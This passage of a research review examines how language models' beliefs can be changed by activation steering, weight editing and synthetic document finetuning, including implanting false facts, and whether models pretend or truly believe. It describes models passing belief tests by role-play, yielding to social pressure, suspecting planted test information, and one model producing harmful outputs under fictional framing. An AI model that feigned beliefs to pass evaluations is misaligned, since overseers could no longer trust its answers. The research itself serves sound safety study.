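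The activations for different means lie along a curve, so a straight line from one to another leaves the curve. When Sarfati and colleagues followed the curve instead, the spread stayed close to 100. A prompt can also widen the spread. After giving the model 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, they switched to numbers with a mean of 700. The model soon predicted the new mean, but with a wider spread that took about 300 tokens to settle. That uncertainty is a sensible response to confusing evidence and fades as more evidence arrives, whereas the straight-line vector creates the same uncertainty without any evidence.

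### Why a truth direction is not a belief

Researchers who want to change factual beliefs often steer along a truth direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on true and false statements. The SDF experiment on credences used the same difference as a probe. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), steering along this direction at the best layer and strength switched almost all yes-or-no verdicts for every model except Qwen.

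But the direction represents truth in general. If it adds 2 to the log odds of every statement the model considers, then in the architect example the credence in school B rises from 0.02 to 0.13, and the credence in school A rises from 0.98 to 0.997. The two add up to more than 1, although the woman attended only one school. To change a single belief, the operator has to add the vector only while the model processes that claim.

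A truth direction may also represent more than truth. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) extracted one direction from value judgments and another from simple facts about alphabetical order, and found the two almost perfectly aligned. If so, steering a model to accept a claim might also make it approve of what the claim describes.

Steering has a smaller effect when the model must do more than give a verdict. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), results on 617 questions changed by 9.1 percentage points between the strongest negative and strongest positive steering along a learned correctness direction. Random directions had no significant effect, so the learned direction matters, but it controls only a small part of the outcome.

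### Steering a premise and measuring what follows

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, steered one claim and measured another that depends on it. They used science questions with supporting premises, such as when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter, so "December" follows from them and "June" contradicts them. The prompt contains a statement that each premise is correct, followed by one of the answers.

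As Llama-2-13B read the word "correct" after each premise, they moved its activations towards "false" along the truth direction, by the average distance between true and false statements. They then used the same direction to measure how true the model represented the answer to be. Answers that followed from the premises became less probable, by up to about 10 percentage points, and answers that contradicted them became more probable. A general push towards "false" would have lowered both, so changing the premises seems to have changed their consequences too.

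But the effect was small. In the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, a similar probe gave answers that followed from the premises an average probability of 0.86, which fell to 0.52 when the text was changed to say that the premises were incorrect. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that steering a premise has much less effect than denying it in words.

Schouten and colleagues also found that, for probes trained on statements without premises, an unrelated premise or a string of random characters often had about as large an effect as the real premise. Training the probes on statements with premises reduced the effect of irrelevant text but did not remove it. They measured results only in the model's activations, so the experiment does not establish that its written answers would have changed. The beliefs they altered came from the prompt, whereas a correction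 usually targets something in the weights.

Steering an internal belief often fails to change what a model does. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied three models with 20 to 70 billion parameters playing games with hidden information, including a form of poker. Probes could usually infer the hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, more accurately than the models could state them. But steering the activations towards a particular belief only weakly affected the models' moves. Writing the belief into the prompt affected them more, though neither method consistently made the models win more.

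*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found a similar gap between reading a model's activations and controlling its behaviour through them. A probe on the activations during reasoning could predict fairly well how settled the model's choice of action was. Steering those activations towards a different action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. According to the paper, the activations may still matter to the choice, since the model may use them in ways that adding a vector does not reproduce.

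Some of these failures may come from how researchers train the probe. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) applies a standard close to the Bayesian one. It sets a model's internal belief to a chosen value and compares the resulting predictions with those an ideal reasoner would make from that belief. Probes trained without a penalty on large weights tended to find directions that fail this test. However, the test covers only what the model predicts next, not its credences in other claims.

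### Steering to edit one fact

Weight editors aim at single facts, and Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *SAKE*, tried to do the same by steering. For each edit, a language model writes about 100 paraphrases of the fact and 10 of its implications. The operator runs the model on these prompts twice, once as they are and once with added text that makes it give the new answer. This produces two clouds of activations. SAKE then computes a linear map from the first cloud to the second:

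h → Ah + b

The map matches both the average and the spread of the clouds. A scope detector applies the map only when a new prompt is close enough to those used for the edit, so the model processes other prompts without it.

Scialanga and colleagues tested SAKE on the popular subjects in RippleEdits. The table shows their results for LLaMA-2-7B alongside those of a simpler method that adds a single difference vector.

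| Method | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Subject aliasing | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 27.5% | 8.3% | 47.7% | 29.9% |
| Single difference vector | 9.6% | 18.1% | 47.7% | 59.4% |
| SAKE | 44.3% | 27.6% | 53.3% | 56.9% |

SAKE did best on the consequences, but like ChainEdit, it worked from a list of implications. The list alone does not explain its score, since MEMIT reached only 17.2% on the first composition test when Scialanga and colleagues gave it the same 10 implications as extra edits. They did not test logical generalization, and they acknowledge that SAKE does not handle reversed relations, such as concluding that Carminowe is Prince's sibling because Prince is Carminowe's sibling.

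SAKE's design limits how far a correction can spread by itself. It changes the activation in the last layer, so no later layer can combine the new fact with others. An answer about a consequence has to come from the map itself or from text the model has already written.

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) reports less encouraging results from 120 RippleEdits cases. On LLaMA-2-7B, SAKE scored 13% and 24% on the two composition tests. The paper's own method, MEGA, steers a range of middle and late layers, where later computation could in principle use the change, but it scored only 7% and 25%. Failed edits may explain part of the gap from the original figures, because SAKE gave the new answer to the edited question itself in only 47% of these cases. MEGA did so in 82%, so failed edits cannot explain most of its errors.

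Steered facts withstood challenges much better than they propagated. Scialanga and colleagues put text before the question that either cast doubt on the new fact or suggested the old one was right. LLaMA-2-7B still gave the new answer in 92% and 98.7% of cases, respectively, when steered with SAKE, compared with 1.3% and 23.3% when edited with ROME, and 0% and 4% when given an "Imagine that" prompt.

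On the odds account, doubts in the prompt lower the log odds, but steering adds the same amount whatever the prompt contains, so strong enough steering outweighs them. It would also outweigh good evidence. If the edit were wrong and a user produced proof, the model would probably still repeat the error, which fails the Bayesian standard as badly as giving in to pressure does.

None of these experiments tested whether steering a model's credence in a stored fact changes its credences in related claims as the rules of probability require. Schouten and colleagues came close, but they studied claims in a prompt, and the RippleEdits scores count only right and wrong answers. The evidence so far suggests that steering can shift a model's beliefs about some consequences in the right direction, but only weakly and unreliably.

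### Reliability and side effects

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared steering with prompting on two Gemma-2 models, using 23 methods and 500 concepts. They measured how clearly each answer expressed the target concept, and also tested fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias, refusals and truthfulness. No steering method beat a written prompt at expressing the concept without also doing more damage on the other tests.

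For most methods, stronger steering increased both the target effect and the damage. When Yang and colleagues switched from English prompts to other languages, the target effect often persisted, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant to the question. The steered concepts were mostly topics and styles, so steering a factual belief could do more or less damage.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steered models towards each of 67 behaviours and measured the change in all the others, using about 128,000 generated answers per model. The side effects were regular enough to forecast before steering, which could help an operator choose a less harmful vector. They also count against the assumption that different concepts have nearly perpendicular directions, because steering one behaviour would then hardly affect the rest.

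Large models sometimes return to the topic while the steering is still on. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain ordinary topics while steering them towards unrelated ones. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation. It restarted and improved its answer 3.8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for four smaller models. Instructing it to return to the topic if it noticed it was off-topic raised the figure to 14.8%.

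Some of this recovery is a response to the text rather than awareness of the steering. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an answer that began off-topic, it corrected itself even more often, in 7% to 13.5% of cases. The equation doesn't account for self-correction because it predicts a one-word answer from a fixed prompt. In a longer answer, the model's own words become part of the context and can count as evidence against the answer the vector favors. An irrelevant topic is easier to notice than a plausible false belief, so 3.8% may overstate how often a model would reject a steered fact.

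## The view that there is no single belief to correct

Weight editing, SDF, argument and steering all try to change a particular belief, but some researchers doubt that a model has a single belief to change. It may have only a range of answers that different prompts bring out. A correction could then change some of those answers but not others, and it would make little sense to ask whether "the" belief had changed. Most of the argument for this view comes from the conceptual half of Hase and colleagues' paper, which lists 12 open problems with editing. They do not claim to have proved that models lack beliefs, and they still think editing is worth pursuing.

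### Whose belief?

A pretrained model learns from many authors who contradict one another, and it can predict a text better by inferring what sort of person wrote it. Hase and colleagues cite Jacob Andreas's proposal that such a model simulates agents rather than being one. On this view, only the simulated authors have beliefs, and which author the model simulates depends on the prompt. An edit that puts Seattle's Space Needle in London does not specify whose belief should change. If it altered what the model writes in the style of an encyclopedia but not in the style of a Seattle tourist, that would not, on this view, be a fault in the editing method.

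One experiment tested the idea by using SDF to teach Qwen3-32B that Qwen3 holds a false belief, for example that the enzyme carbonic anhydrase uses magnesium, when it uses zinc. A model that predicts what Qwen3 would say might then give the wrong metal itself, while a model that had only learned a fact about Qwen3 would have no reason to. For most of the harmless claims, the model gave the false answer more often when the system prompt called it Qwen than when it called it Claude. The effect was moderate, and much weaker for false beliefs that could hurt a user. The prompt may also have worked as an instruction to play a role, so the result gives only limited support to the simulator reading.

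Other researchers compare a language model to a database, which holds whatever people put into it. If two entries conflict, the database's maintainers are to blame. If a model is like this, the operator has to supply every ripple effect of a correction, as ChainEdit tries to do, and has no reason to expect the model to produce any. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) gives a reason to doubt the comparison. A library only passes on references its authors made, whereas a language model can invent a name for something new, which is easier to explain if the model has beliefs and intentions.

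These readings make failures hard to diagnose, because a benchmark gives the same score whatever the cause. Suppose an edited model names Inter Miami as Messi's club but still puts him in the French league. The editing method may have failed, or the model may be bad at keeping its beliefs consistent. The model may also be imitating inconsistent text, in which case it has no beliefs of its own to keep consistent.

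### No training in revision

Even if a model has beliefs of its own, an edit has to change them as a rational reasoner would, and Hase and colleagues see no reason why a few steps of gradient descent should do this. Pretraining uses a fixed body of text, and post-training rewards truthful answers using a fixed set of human judgments. Neither stage requires the model to take in new information and work out what else it changes. Some setting of the weights may represent the properly revised beliefs, but making "Cowboy Carter" more likely after "Beyoncé's last studio album is" will not necessarily produce it. Hase and colleagues do mention one contrary finding, that during fine-tuning models sometimes rely more on data that helps them predict later data.

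*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) considers a stronger argument, that a finished model has no beliefs at all. On this argument, having beliefs requires being able to revise them in response to strong counter-evidence, and a finished model no longer learns. One reply is that a model can still learn from its prompt. But this may show only that it has occurrent beliefs, which are active in the current conversation, and not dispositional beliefs, which persist when they are not in use. Correcting a model's weights is an attempt to change a dispositional belief.

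A rational reviser also needs to know which beliefs to keep when it must give some up. AGM theorists rank beliefs by entrenchment, and the philosopher W. V. Quine described a web of belief in which the central beliefs are the hardest to overturn. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) looked for similarly protected beliefs in eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. They challenged five claims, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is not flat, using social pressure and general scepticism but no evidence against the claims. Gemini, for instance, accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the user established that they were friends and that friends trust each other.

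Sokol and colleagues found conversations in which models reversed or suspended these commitments, though some newer models resisted for longer. Such examples do not show how often models give way, and the study did not test whether models hold on to central claims more than peripheral ones. Still, the findings suggest that two conversations could lead a model to resolve the same contradiction by dropping different beliefs. It would then be unclear which revision, if either, was the model's own.

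### Two measures of confidence

As the example of Beyoncé's album showed, a correction can change a model's token probabilities without changing the confidence it states. Editing the whole sentence, including the stated confidence, does not make the two agree. A model that is certain to output the title followed by "I am 80% sure" gives the title a probability of 100%, so its token probabilities make it look overconfident. Researchers cannot check which measure is right because they have no independent record of what the model knows.

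Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, a paper that Hase co-wrote, propose a way out. They ask the model whether a claim *p* is the case, add up the probabilities of all the answers that assent (*A*) and all those that dissent (*D*), and ignore the rest:

credence in *p* = A / (A + D)

If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to answers like "yes" and "indeed", 0.2 to answers like "no", and 0.2 to evasions, its credence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Remarks such as "I am quite sure" do not count towards *A*. Hofweber and colleagues say rationality also requires these remarks to match the credence. On their definition, the model in the Beyoncé example has one credence and reports it inaccurately.

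The definition makes experiments comparable, but it does not show that the model's reasoning and actions follow the token probabilities rather than the remark. Hofweber and colleagues also limit the definition to revealed belief, because it would give the wrong result for a model that lies.

### Corrections with no agreed outcome

Some corrections would be hard to score even if everyone agreed that models have beliefs. For a claim such as "Obama and Trudeau are compatriots", the philosopher David Lewis's approach would be to look for the possible world most like ours in which the claim is true, but it is often unclear which world that is. Ordinary corrections can have the same problem. If a model learns that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, there are many other possible addresses and little reason to favor any one of them.

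The right answer can also depend on what the model already believed. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a green apple is evidence for it. Seeing the apple proves the claim if it was the last unobserved object in the world and every raven so far was black, but provides almost no evidence if billions of other objects remain unobserved. Two rational observers can therefore draw different conclusions from the same apple, so we would need to know a model's background beliefs to judge its conclusion. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had taken these beliefs into account.

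The problem is worst for the most fundamental beliefs. An operator might test a method on a drastic change, such as making the model believe that the moon is made of cheese, because a method that succeeds there can probably handle easier cases. But nobody can list everything else that would then be different, from the Apollo samples to the history of the solar system, so people agree least about what counts as passing these hardest tests.

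Benchmarks usually list one correct answer, which hides cases where there is no single belief to correct. Hase and colleagues found that some labels are doubtful even before an edit. One dataset marks "Los Angeles is known for its food" as false, and another gives "actor" as Tom Hanks's profession, although a web search lists 13. Asking more people does not always help, because if half the annotators give a consequence a probability of 10% and the other half give it 90%, the average of 50% represents nobody's opinion.

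This objection weakens some of the evidence against weight editing more than the rest. If Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then Prince is Carminowe's sibling in any possible world, so an answer that contradicts this is wrong. The objection also doesn't apply to Hase and colleagues' artificial world, because they set its probabilities themselves. It applies more strongly to rules that are only usually true, such as inferring nationality from birthplace, and to the remote consequences of absurd claims. Slocum and colleagues settle many such questions by writing a description of the world before training, but their test then measures agreement with that description, so a model whose answers described a different but coherent world would get a low score.

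### Believing and pretending

Models readily play characters, so a model that answers as if a claim were true may only be role-playing. The partial replication of Wang and colleagues' SDF work compared two copies of Llama 3.3 70B. The experimenter trained one on 10,000 documents asserting that honey spoils quickly. The other had no such training, only a system prompt telling it to pretend that the claim was true and to answer every question accordingly. The prompted model scored 100% on all four of Wang and colleagues' main tests of belief, well above the trained one. It still scored about 100% when the prompt also contained the true fact, or a warning that it had just learned something false.

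One answer is that the tests are meant for models that nobody has told to pretend. A pregnancy test is still good even though someone could fool it by adding hormones to the sample. The experimenter accepted this for ordinary models but not for experiments that try to instil a belief, because a model may take an implausible statement as a cue to play along. For example, if researchers try to convince a model that it can escape its developer's control, and it then tries to escape, they would want to know whether it meant to or was acting out a story.

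The proposed improvement uses a false belief that conflicts with one of the model's learned values. Developers train models not to harm users, so a model that is only pretending to believe a claim should stop when the pretence would hurt someone, while a model that believes it would have no reason to stop. The experimenter trained Llama on documents claiming that bleach is a good sports drink, then asked questions as a user who was about to drink it. The pretending model went along with this most often, but only 20% of the time.

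That result is weak evidence about whether SDF instils belief, since the trained model also scored low on some ordinary tests of the bleach claim. The documents may have contradicted themselves or been too few. A suggested fix is to implant a claim that is harmless alone and dangerous only in combination with another fact, so that the generator does not write unconvincing documents. A model may also keep up a pretence when there is a threat of harm. DeepSeek's R1 model produced harmful outputs in a scenario that its reasoning described as fictional.

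*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a problem with testing lie detectors for language models. Researchers need cases in which a model states something it believes to be false. But some prompts seem to change what the model believes, so a statement that contradicts its usual answer may be honest in that context.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that what a model pretends to believe can differ measurably from what it believes. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, such as Darwin, and tested claims that each character would have accepted but are now known to be false. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character made the model identify as the character 98% of the time. But on a probe scale where false statements average 0 and true ones 1, the score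 for the characters' false claims rose by only 0.05. When a user asked "Are you sure?" and mentioned that many experts disagree, the model defended these claims 14% of the time, compared with 65% for claims that were true both then and now. It often backed down while staying in character.

A longer procedure, which trains a model on a character's outlook and on descriptions of itself as that character, had a deeper effect. The model then defended the false claims 62% of the time and denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore found a continuum between acting and believing. Their probes may partly track how plausible a statement sounds, and a probe score predicted only weakly which claims a model would defend. Both measures are useful because, as the honey experiment suggests, a model instructed firmly enough to pretend can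 pass tests that consist only of questions.

### Replies from philosophy

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or a designed tool. This excludes thermometers, because we can explain their behaviour well without beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents have beliefs according to every viable theory of this kind and every viable theory that identifies beliefs with certain dispositions. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a modest version, in which models can have "lean" beliefs that function as beliefs without the experience or rich integration of human ones.

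*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) is more cautious. Saying that a phone "thinks" its owner is in the car park is harmless because nobody would try to reason with the phone, but people do try to reason with chatbots, which makes the shorthand easier to take literally. Murray Shanahan, who wrote the paper, later explained in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that it was about the use of words and did not claim that models are nothing but next-token predictors.

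On Dennett's account, a model could simulate many authors and still have beliefs, provided that attributing them predicts what it does. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tests this directly. Its authors asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment turned out. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. They then assumed that a single hidden credence *z* lay behind all 16 answers, with the chance of a "yes" decision given by

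log odds of "yes" = α + β × (log odds of *z*)

where α and β are constants for each question. They estimated *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases correctly, where guessing would give 50%. In the best models, the stated probability alone provided over 90% of this predictive power, so their words and choices mostly agreed. Weaker models did much worse, and often decided differently when the same choice came as a bet instead of a probability threshold.

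The same experiments also partly support the sceptics. When a model reasoned about one case several times, about half the variation in its stated probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning it had just written. Part of the belief therefore came from the conversation rather than the weights, so a correction to the weights may not control it.

Hofweber and colleagues give the sceptics a different reply, arguing that training can turn a model's internal states into beliefs. A belief, unlike something imagined, is defective if it is false. A pretrained model's internal states only have to help predict text, which they could do well while misrepresenting the world, so they are not beliefs. Training that rewards truthful answers gives the states a new purpose, and they can then become beliefs to which the requirements of consistency apply. However, Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that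 human raters can reward only what they think is true. The argument also concerns whether a model ought to be consistent, and a model that ought to be may still fail. The argument raises a difficulty for SDF too, because SDF returns to predicting text and rewards the model for matching the documents whether or not they are true.

A more practical reply is that safety does not depend on whether models really have beliefs. If a corrected model answers and acts consistently in every task that matters, a developer can rely on it. This is reasonable, provided the tasks include some in which a model that was only pretending to accept the correction would have a reason to stop pretending. Otherwise, a model could be consistent throughout testing and then drop the new claim when its actions have real consequences.

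The sceptics' case would be stronger if corrections regularly held for one persona but not another, or changed token probabilities but not stated confidence or decisions. It would be weaker if a single credence, estimated from some of a corrected model's answers, predicted the rest, even under other personas and when acting on the claim conflicted with the model's other aims. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* provides a method for testing this but applies it only to uncorrected models. A fair test would compare the model before and after correction and include a copy told to pretend it held the corrected belief. If a single credence predicted that copy's answers just as well, the role-play objection would stand.

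## One set of false facts, implanted three ways

The five views disagree first about whether a model also updates what a correction implies and whether the new belief withstands a challenge. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on one method at a time, with different models, facts and questions, so a weight edit's score on RippleEdits is hard to compare with SDF's score on a test of belief. Slocum and colleagues avoided this problem by implanting the same 24 false facts with a prompt, weight edits and SDF, then giving the resulting models the same tests.

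### The facts and the methods

They sorted the facts by how much of the model's knowledge stood against them.

| Class | Number | Example | What the model already has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Cakes bake at 450°F | Basic knowledge that contradicts the fact |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete seals its own cracks by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge that contradicts it on inspection |
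| Before the cutoff | 5 | In August 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution | Some text about the real event |
| After the cutoff | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing |

The classes range from facts that must displace existing knowledge, such as the cake fact, which contradicts countless recipes, to events after the training cutoff, which have nothing to displace. For that last class, Slocum and colleagues took surprising real events, such as the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria, and described a world in which they had not happened. (Their published list describes one of these events, the June 2025 attacks on Minnesota lawmakers, as it really occurred, probably by mistake.) The false versions were often more plausible than the truth, and the untrained model already tended to favour them, so high scores in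 this class are weak evidence of how well the methods work.

All three methods started from Llama 3.3 70B and implanted one false fact at a time. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible. Slocum and colleagues kept the one that worked best when the model had to choose between full accounts of the true and false worlds. That prompt worked better than pasting the false account into the prompt or adding 20 sample exchanges, eight of which affirmed the false fact.

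For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which accepts only simple substitutions. So they split each account into single-sentence claims and had another model rewrite each claim as a subject, an old object and a new object. For SDF, they used 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages.

In most of the tests, another Claude model read each answer and decided whether it fitted the false account, fitted the true one or was ambiguous. The score is

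implanted belief rate = answers that fit the false account / (answers that fit the false account + answers that fit the true account)

This rate leaves out evasions, as Hofweber and colleagues' definition of credence does. If 12 of 40 answers fit the false account, 4 fit the true one and 24 are ambiguous, the rate is 75%, although only 30% of the answers fit the false account. The omission matters most for events after the cutoff, where the untrained model declined to answer about half of the direct questions and the SDF model declined about a fifth.

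### Whether the fact spreads

Three tests check whether a model uses the implanted fact when nobody mentions it. In the cake example, they work as follows:

- **Downstream tasks.** The model writes code for a smart oven, or builds a web page with a sample recipe.
- **Causal implications.** The model answers a question about a direct consequence, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs for hot equipment.
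- **Fermi estimates.** The model makes a rough calculation from several guesses, such as how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Hotter ovens wear out at a different rate, so the baking temperature should affect the total.

Models given a false fact through prompting or SDF used it at high rates in the downstream tasks, except when it was egregious, and also applied it in the questions and estimates. In one case, a false belief about gravity affected a model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. AlphaEdit largely failed all three tests. SDF's success on the downstream tasks is more notable because those tasks, with their lists of tools and requirements, look very little like the documents used in SDF training.

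The published answers illustrate what passing means. One subtle falsehood is that financial traders unconsciously choose prices that match Fibonacci ratios, and that a fictional Dr. Elena Marconi discovered this in 2018. When a user asked whether a master's degree in finance should require psychology courses, the SDF model and the prompted model both recommended them and cited Marconi. The edited model weighed the arguments on each side and didn't mention her.

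The user also asked for a Fermi estimate of the tuition revenue from graduate programmes that combine behavioural psychology and quantitative finance. The SDF model's answer was about $66 million, the prompted model's $23 million and the edited model's $23.4 million. The prompted model's answer included the Fibonacci discovery as a reason for the programmes' growth, but its total was almost the same as the edited model's, which did not use the discovery.

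These are single answers, so the amounts may differ by chance. But the judge's instructions are to look for specific details of the false account, not for a change in the final number, so a high score means that the model used the fact in its reasoning. The Bayesian standard also requires the conclusion to move by the right amount, which this test doesn't measure.

### Why the edits did not spread

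Slocum and colleagues found that AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a fact without the rest. They attribute much of this to a tradeoff in the length of each edit. If an edit is as short as "The amendment passed by 52%–48%", the model can't connect it with Kansas or with the other edits about the same vote. Adding the state, the year and the topic supplies the connection, but the model's activations at the end of the grammatical subject then reflect all the words before that point. This makes the key that AlphaEdit edits specific to that phrasing, and a question worded differently may not produce it.

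More effort did not help. When Slocum and colleagues edited in many rewordings of each claim, the scores did not consistently improve.

In one respect the comparison puts weight editing at a disadvantage, because AlphaEdit was built to replace single associations, not to implant a whole account. The experiment also left out methods such as ChainEdit and JNO, which plan the consequences of an edit. But each account was split into claims, so AlphaEdit received many of the supporting details and implications, and the edited models still did not connect them.

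Prompting spread the facts much better, but a model can reason from an account without accepting it, as with the "Imagine that" prompts. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, the partial replication of earlier SDF work, treats a prompted falsehood more as a check on the tests than as an alternative to SDF. If the prompted model scores well on a test, that test can't distinguish believing a claim from reasoning from it without accepting it. By this reasoning, none of the three tests of spread is enough to establish belief.

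### Whether the fact survives a challenge

Slocum and colleagues first asked each model open questions about its implanted fact, then repeated the exercise under three kinds of pressure.

In one test, a system prompt told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and instructed it to answer from common sense and first principles, according to "what you actually believe, not what you were taught". In the critique task, the model had to find the error in an answer that agreed with the implanted fact. It was told that a different model with some false beliefs had written the answer. In the debate, Claude 4 Sonnet spent four turns pointing out contradictions and trying to change the model's mind.

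The warning lowered belief only slightly in the SDF models but substantially in the prompted ones. In the critique task, the SDF models usually failed to find the error unless the fact was among the least plausible. In the debate, they mostly kept their position and often tried to persuade their opponent with details from the synthetic documents, while the prompted models often gave way. The edited models did badly here too.

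Kansas voters actually rejected the amendment. After the warning, the SDF model still answered that it had passed by 52% to 48%, but the prompted model answered that it had failed. In the critique task, the prompted model even gave the real figure, 59% against. The correct answer had been in its weights throughout, which explains why prompted beliefs spread so well and then collapse. The model can use the prompt at every step of a task, but it can return to its old belief once something gives it a reason to disregard the prompt.

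However, the warning was a harder test for the prompted model, because a search for suspicious claims would turn up the one at the top of the conversation. The SDF model had no such clue. When Slocum and colleagues asked SDF models to name the false claim they had recently learned, those trained with the document tag and web pages almost never could on the first attempt. An SDF model may therefore keep its belief after a warning partly because it can't identify which belief is suspect. This can't be the whole explanation, because the critique and the debate both identified the disputed claim, and SDF still did much better than prompting.

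The debate also tests resistance to pressure more than response to evidence. In the published Kansas debate, Claude argued that a four-point margin was too narrow to change the law so abruptly. This is a poor argument because a narrow majority can amend a constitution. Claude also never cited the actual result. A well-informed person who believed the amendment had passed would have had no reason to back down.

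### Evidence, contradiction and harm

Slocum and colleagues also gave the SDF model better evidence, by having it run a simulated web search that returned the full true account. Its belief in the implanted facts fell substantially. They then reversed the experiment, giving the untrained model a search result that supported the false account. For most kinds of fact, this moved the untrained model towards the falsehood about as far as the true account had moved the SDF model towards the truth.

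So an implanted belief seems to give way to a search result about as readily as a belief from pretraining does. That counts in favour of calling it a belief, but it reflects badly on the model's judgement, because the model without the implant accepted claims it had good reason to reject. Accounts in the system prompt had the least effect, accounts from users had more, and accounts from web searches had the most. Slocum and colleagues warn that an agent with web access could come across evidence that undoes an implanted fact.

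A single contradictory fact had much less effect than a full account. When the user pointed out a fact about the world that did not fit the implanted belief, the SDF models usually kept the belief, but only by accepting two conflicting claims. They often remarked vaguely that the question required a "nuanced understanding".

The replication's bleach test had no well-trained SDF model to compare with the pretending one. Slocum and colleagues ran a similar test of whether a model is only pretending, using facts that SDF had implanted successfully. They told a model without SDF training to pretend that a fact was true, then created situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm. On subtle facts and events before the cutoff, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the SDF model did.

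In their experiments, the pretence also weakened when they told the model to scrutinise its own reasoning. This conflicts with the replication's honey test, in which the pretending model still scored nearly 100% after a similar warning. The two experiments used different facts, but it isn't clear whether that explains the conflict. Because of this conflict, the harm test is better evidence that SDF does more than teach a role.

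### A law that the model uses and rejects

SDF's results were much less consistent for egregiously false facts. After training on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity, Llama used the law to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to critique a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. Wang and colleagues had seen a similar inconsistency in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they showed it the false law and the true one together.

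To solve a physics problem, the model only needs a formula, and it readily recalls the one in the 40,000 documents it was recently trained on. Critiquing the text also requires comparing that formula with the rest of what it knows about physics, almost all of which fits an inverse square law. SDF had added a new law without removing the old one or the knowledge that supports it, so the model was partly disposed to treat each law as true.

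The pattern held for other egregious facts. Asking for a critique greatly reduced belief in them, and neither SDF nor prompting produced much belief when the model had to compare the full true and false accounts. When Slocum and colleagues also gave an SDF model their best system prompt, belief rose slightly for subtle facts and events before the cutoff but fell significantly for egregious facts. They don't explain the fall, but stating an absurd claim openly may lead the model to check it.

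Smith and colleagues call this work an excellent case study in testing whether a model holds a belief, but think doubts about role-play and sensitivity to context still apply to beliefs from SDF. They also argue that how much a belief varies with context probably depends mostly on its content rather than on how the model acquired it. The Kansas and gravity results support this, since both came from the same model and training procedure.

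### Longer reasoning

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model would drop a false belief if it had time to notice the contradictions. The test used Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before it answers, and two false facts from each class except events after the cutoff. They asked the model for up to 30 steps of thought, for increasingly rigorous analysis, or for thinking that simulated anything from five seconds to a full working day. They also forced it to use an exact number of reasoning tokens. In every case, they told it to question its knowledge and look for contradictions.

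None of this consistently reduced belief in the false facts. In one answer about cakes, Qwen wrote that 350°F was the usual advice, discussed both temperatures and answered 450°F. Its reasoning switched between the true and false claims in at most 10% of cases. Most of these switches were towards the truth for egregious false facts, but towards the falsehood for more plausible ones.

The experiment stopped at 1,200 tokens because beyond that Qwen only repeated itself. Reasoning models now work productively for far longer, so the result doesn't show what they would do. Slocum and colleagues suggest that Qwen's training had not rewarded it for questioning its own firm beliefs. A model rewarded for this might use the extra tokens better.

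A model could also suspect that someone planted a fact and still answer as if it were true. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a search for such suspicions in the reasoning of SDF-trained models, including relatives of OpenAI's o3. Small models graded about 80,000 samples for signs that the model suspected the information was there to test it. A stronger model then regraded every sample they flagged, and the researchers read the highest-scoring ones. They did not measure how many real suspicions the small models missed, so the search could not rule out such suspicions.

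### What the standard probe detects

Slocum and colleagues also looked for differences in the models' activations. They trained a standard truth probe on 200 statements about ordinary things, such as whether a passage about a Colombian airline describes a company or a plant. They applied it to multiple-choice questions about the implanted facts, pairing each question once with the false answer and once with the true one. They counted the implanted belief as detected only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

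The probe did so at high rates for both SDF and prompting, except on the most egregious facts. Since the prompted models abandoned many of these facts under pressure, a high score on this probe can't be evidence of lasting belief. It may reflect only what the model treats as true in the current context. This would fit another result, that a warning to scrutinise its beliefs lowered the probe's score more in a prompted model than in an SDF model.

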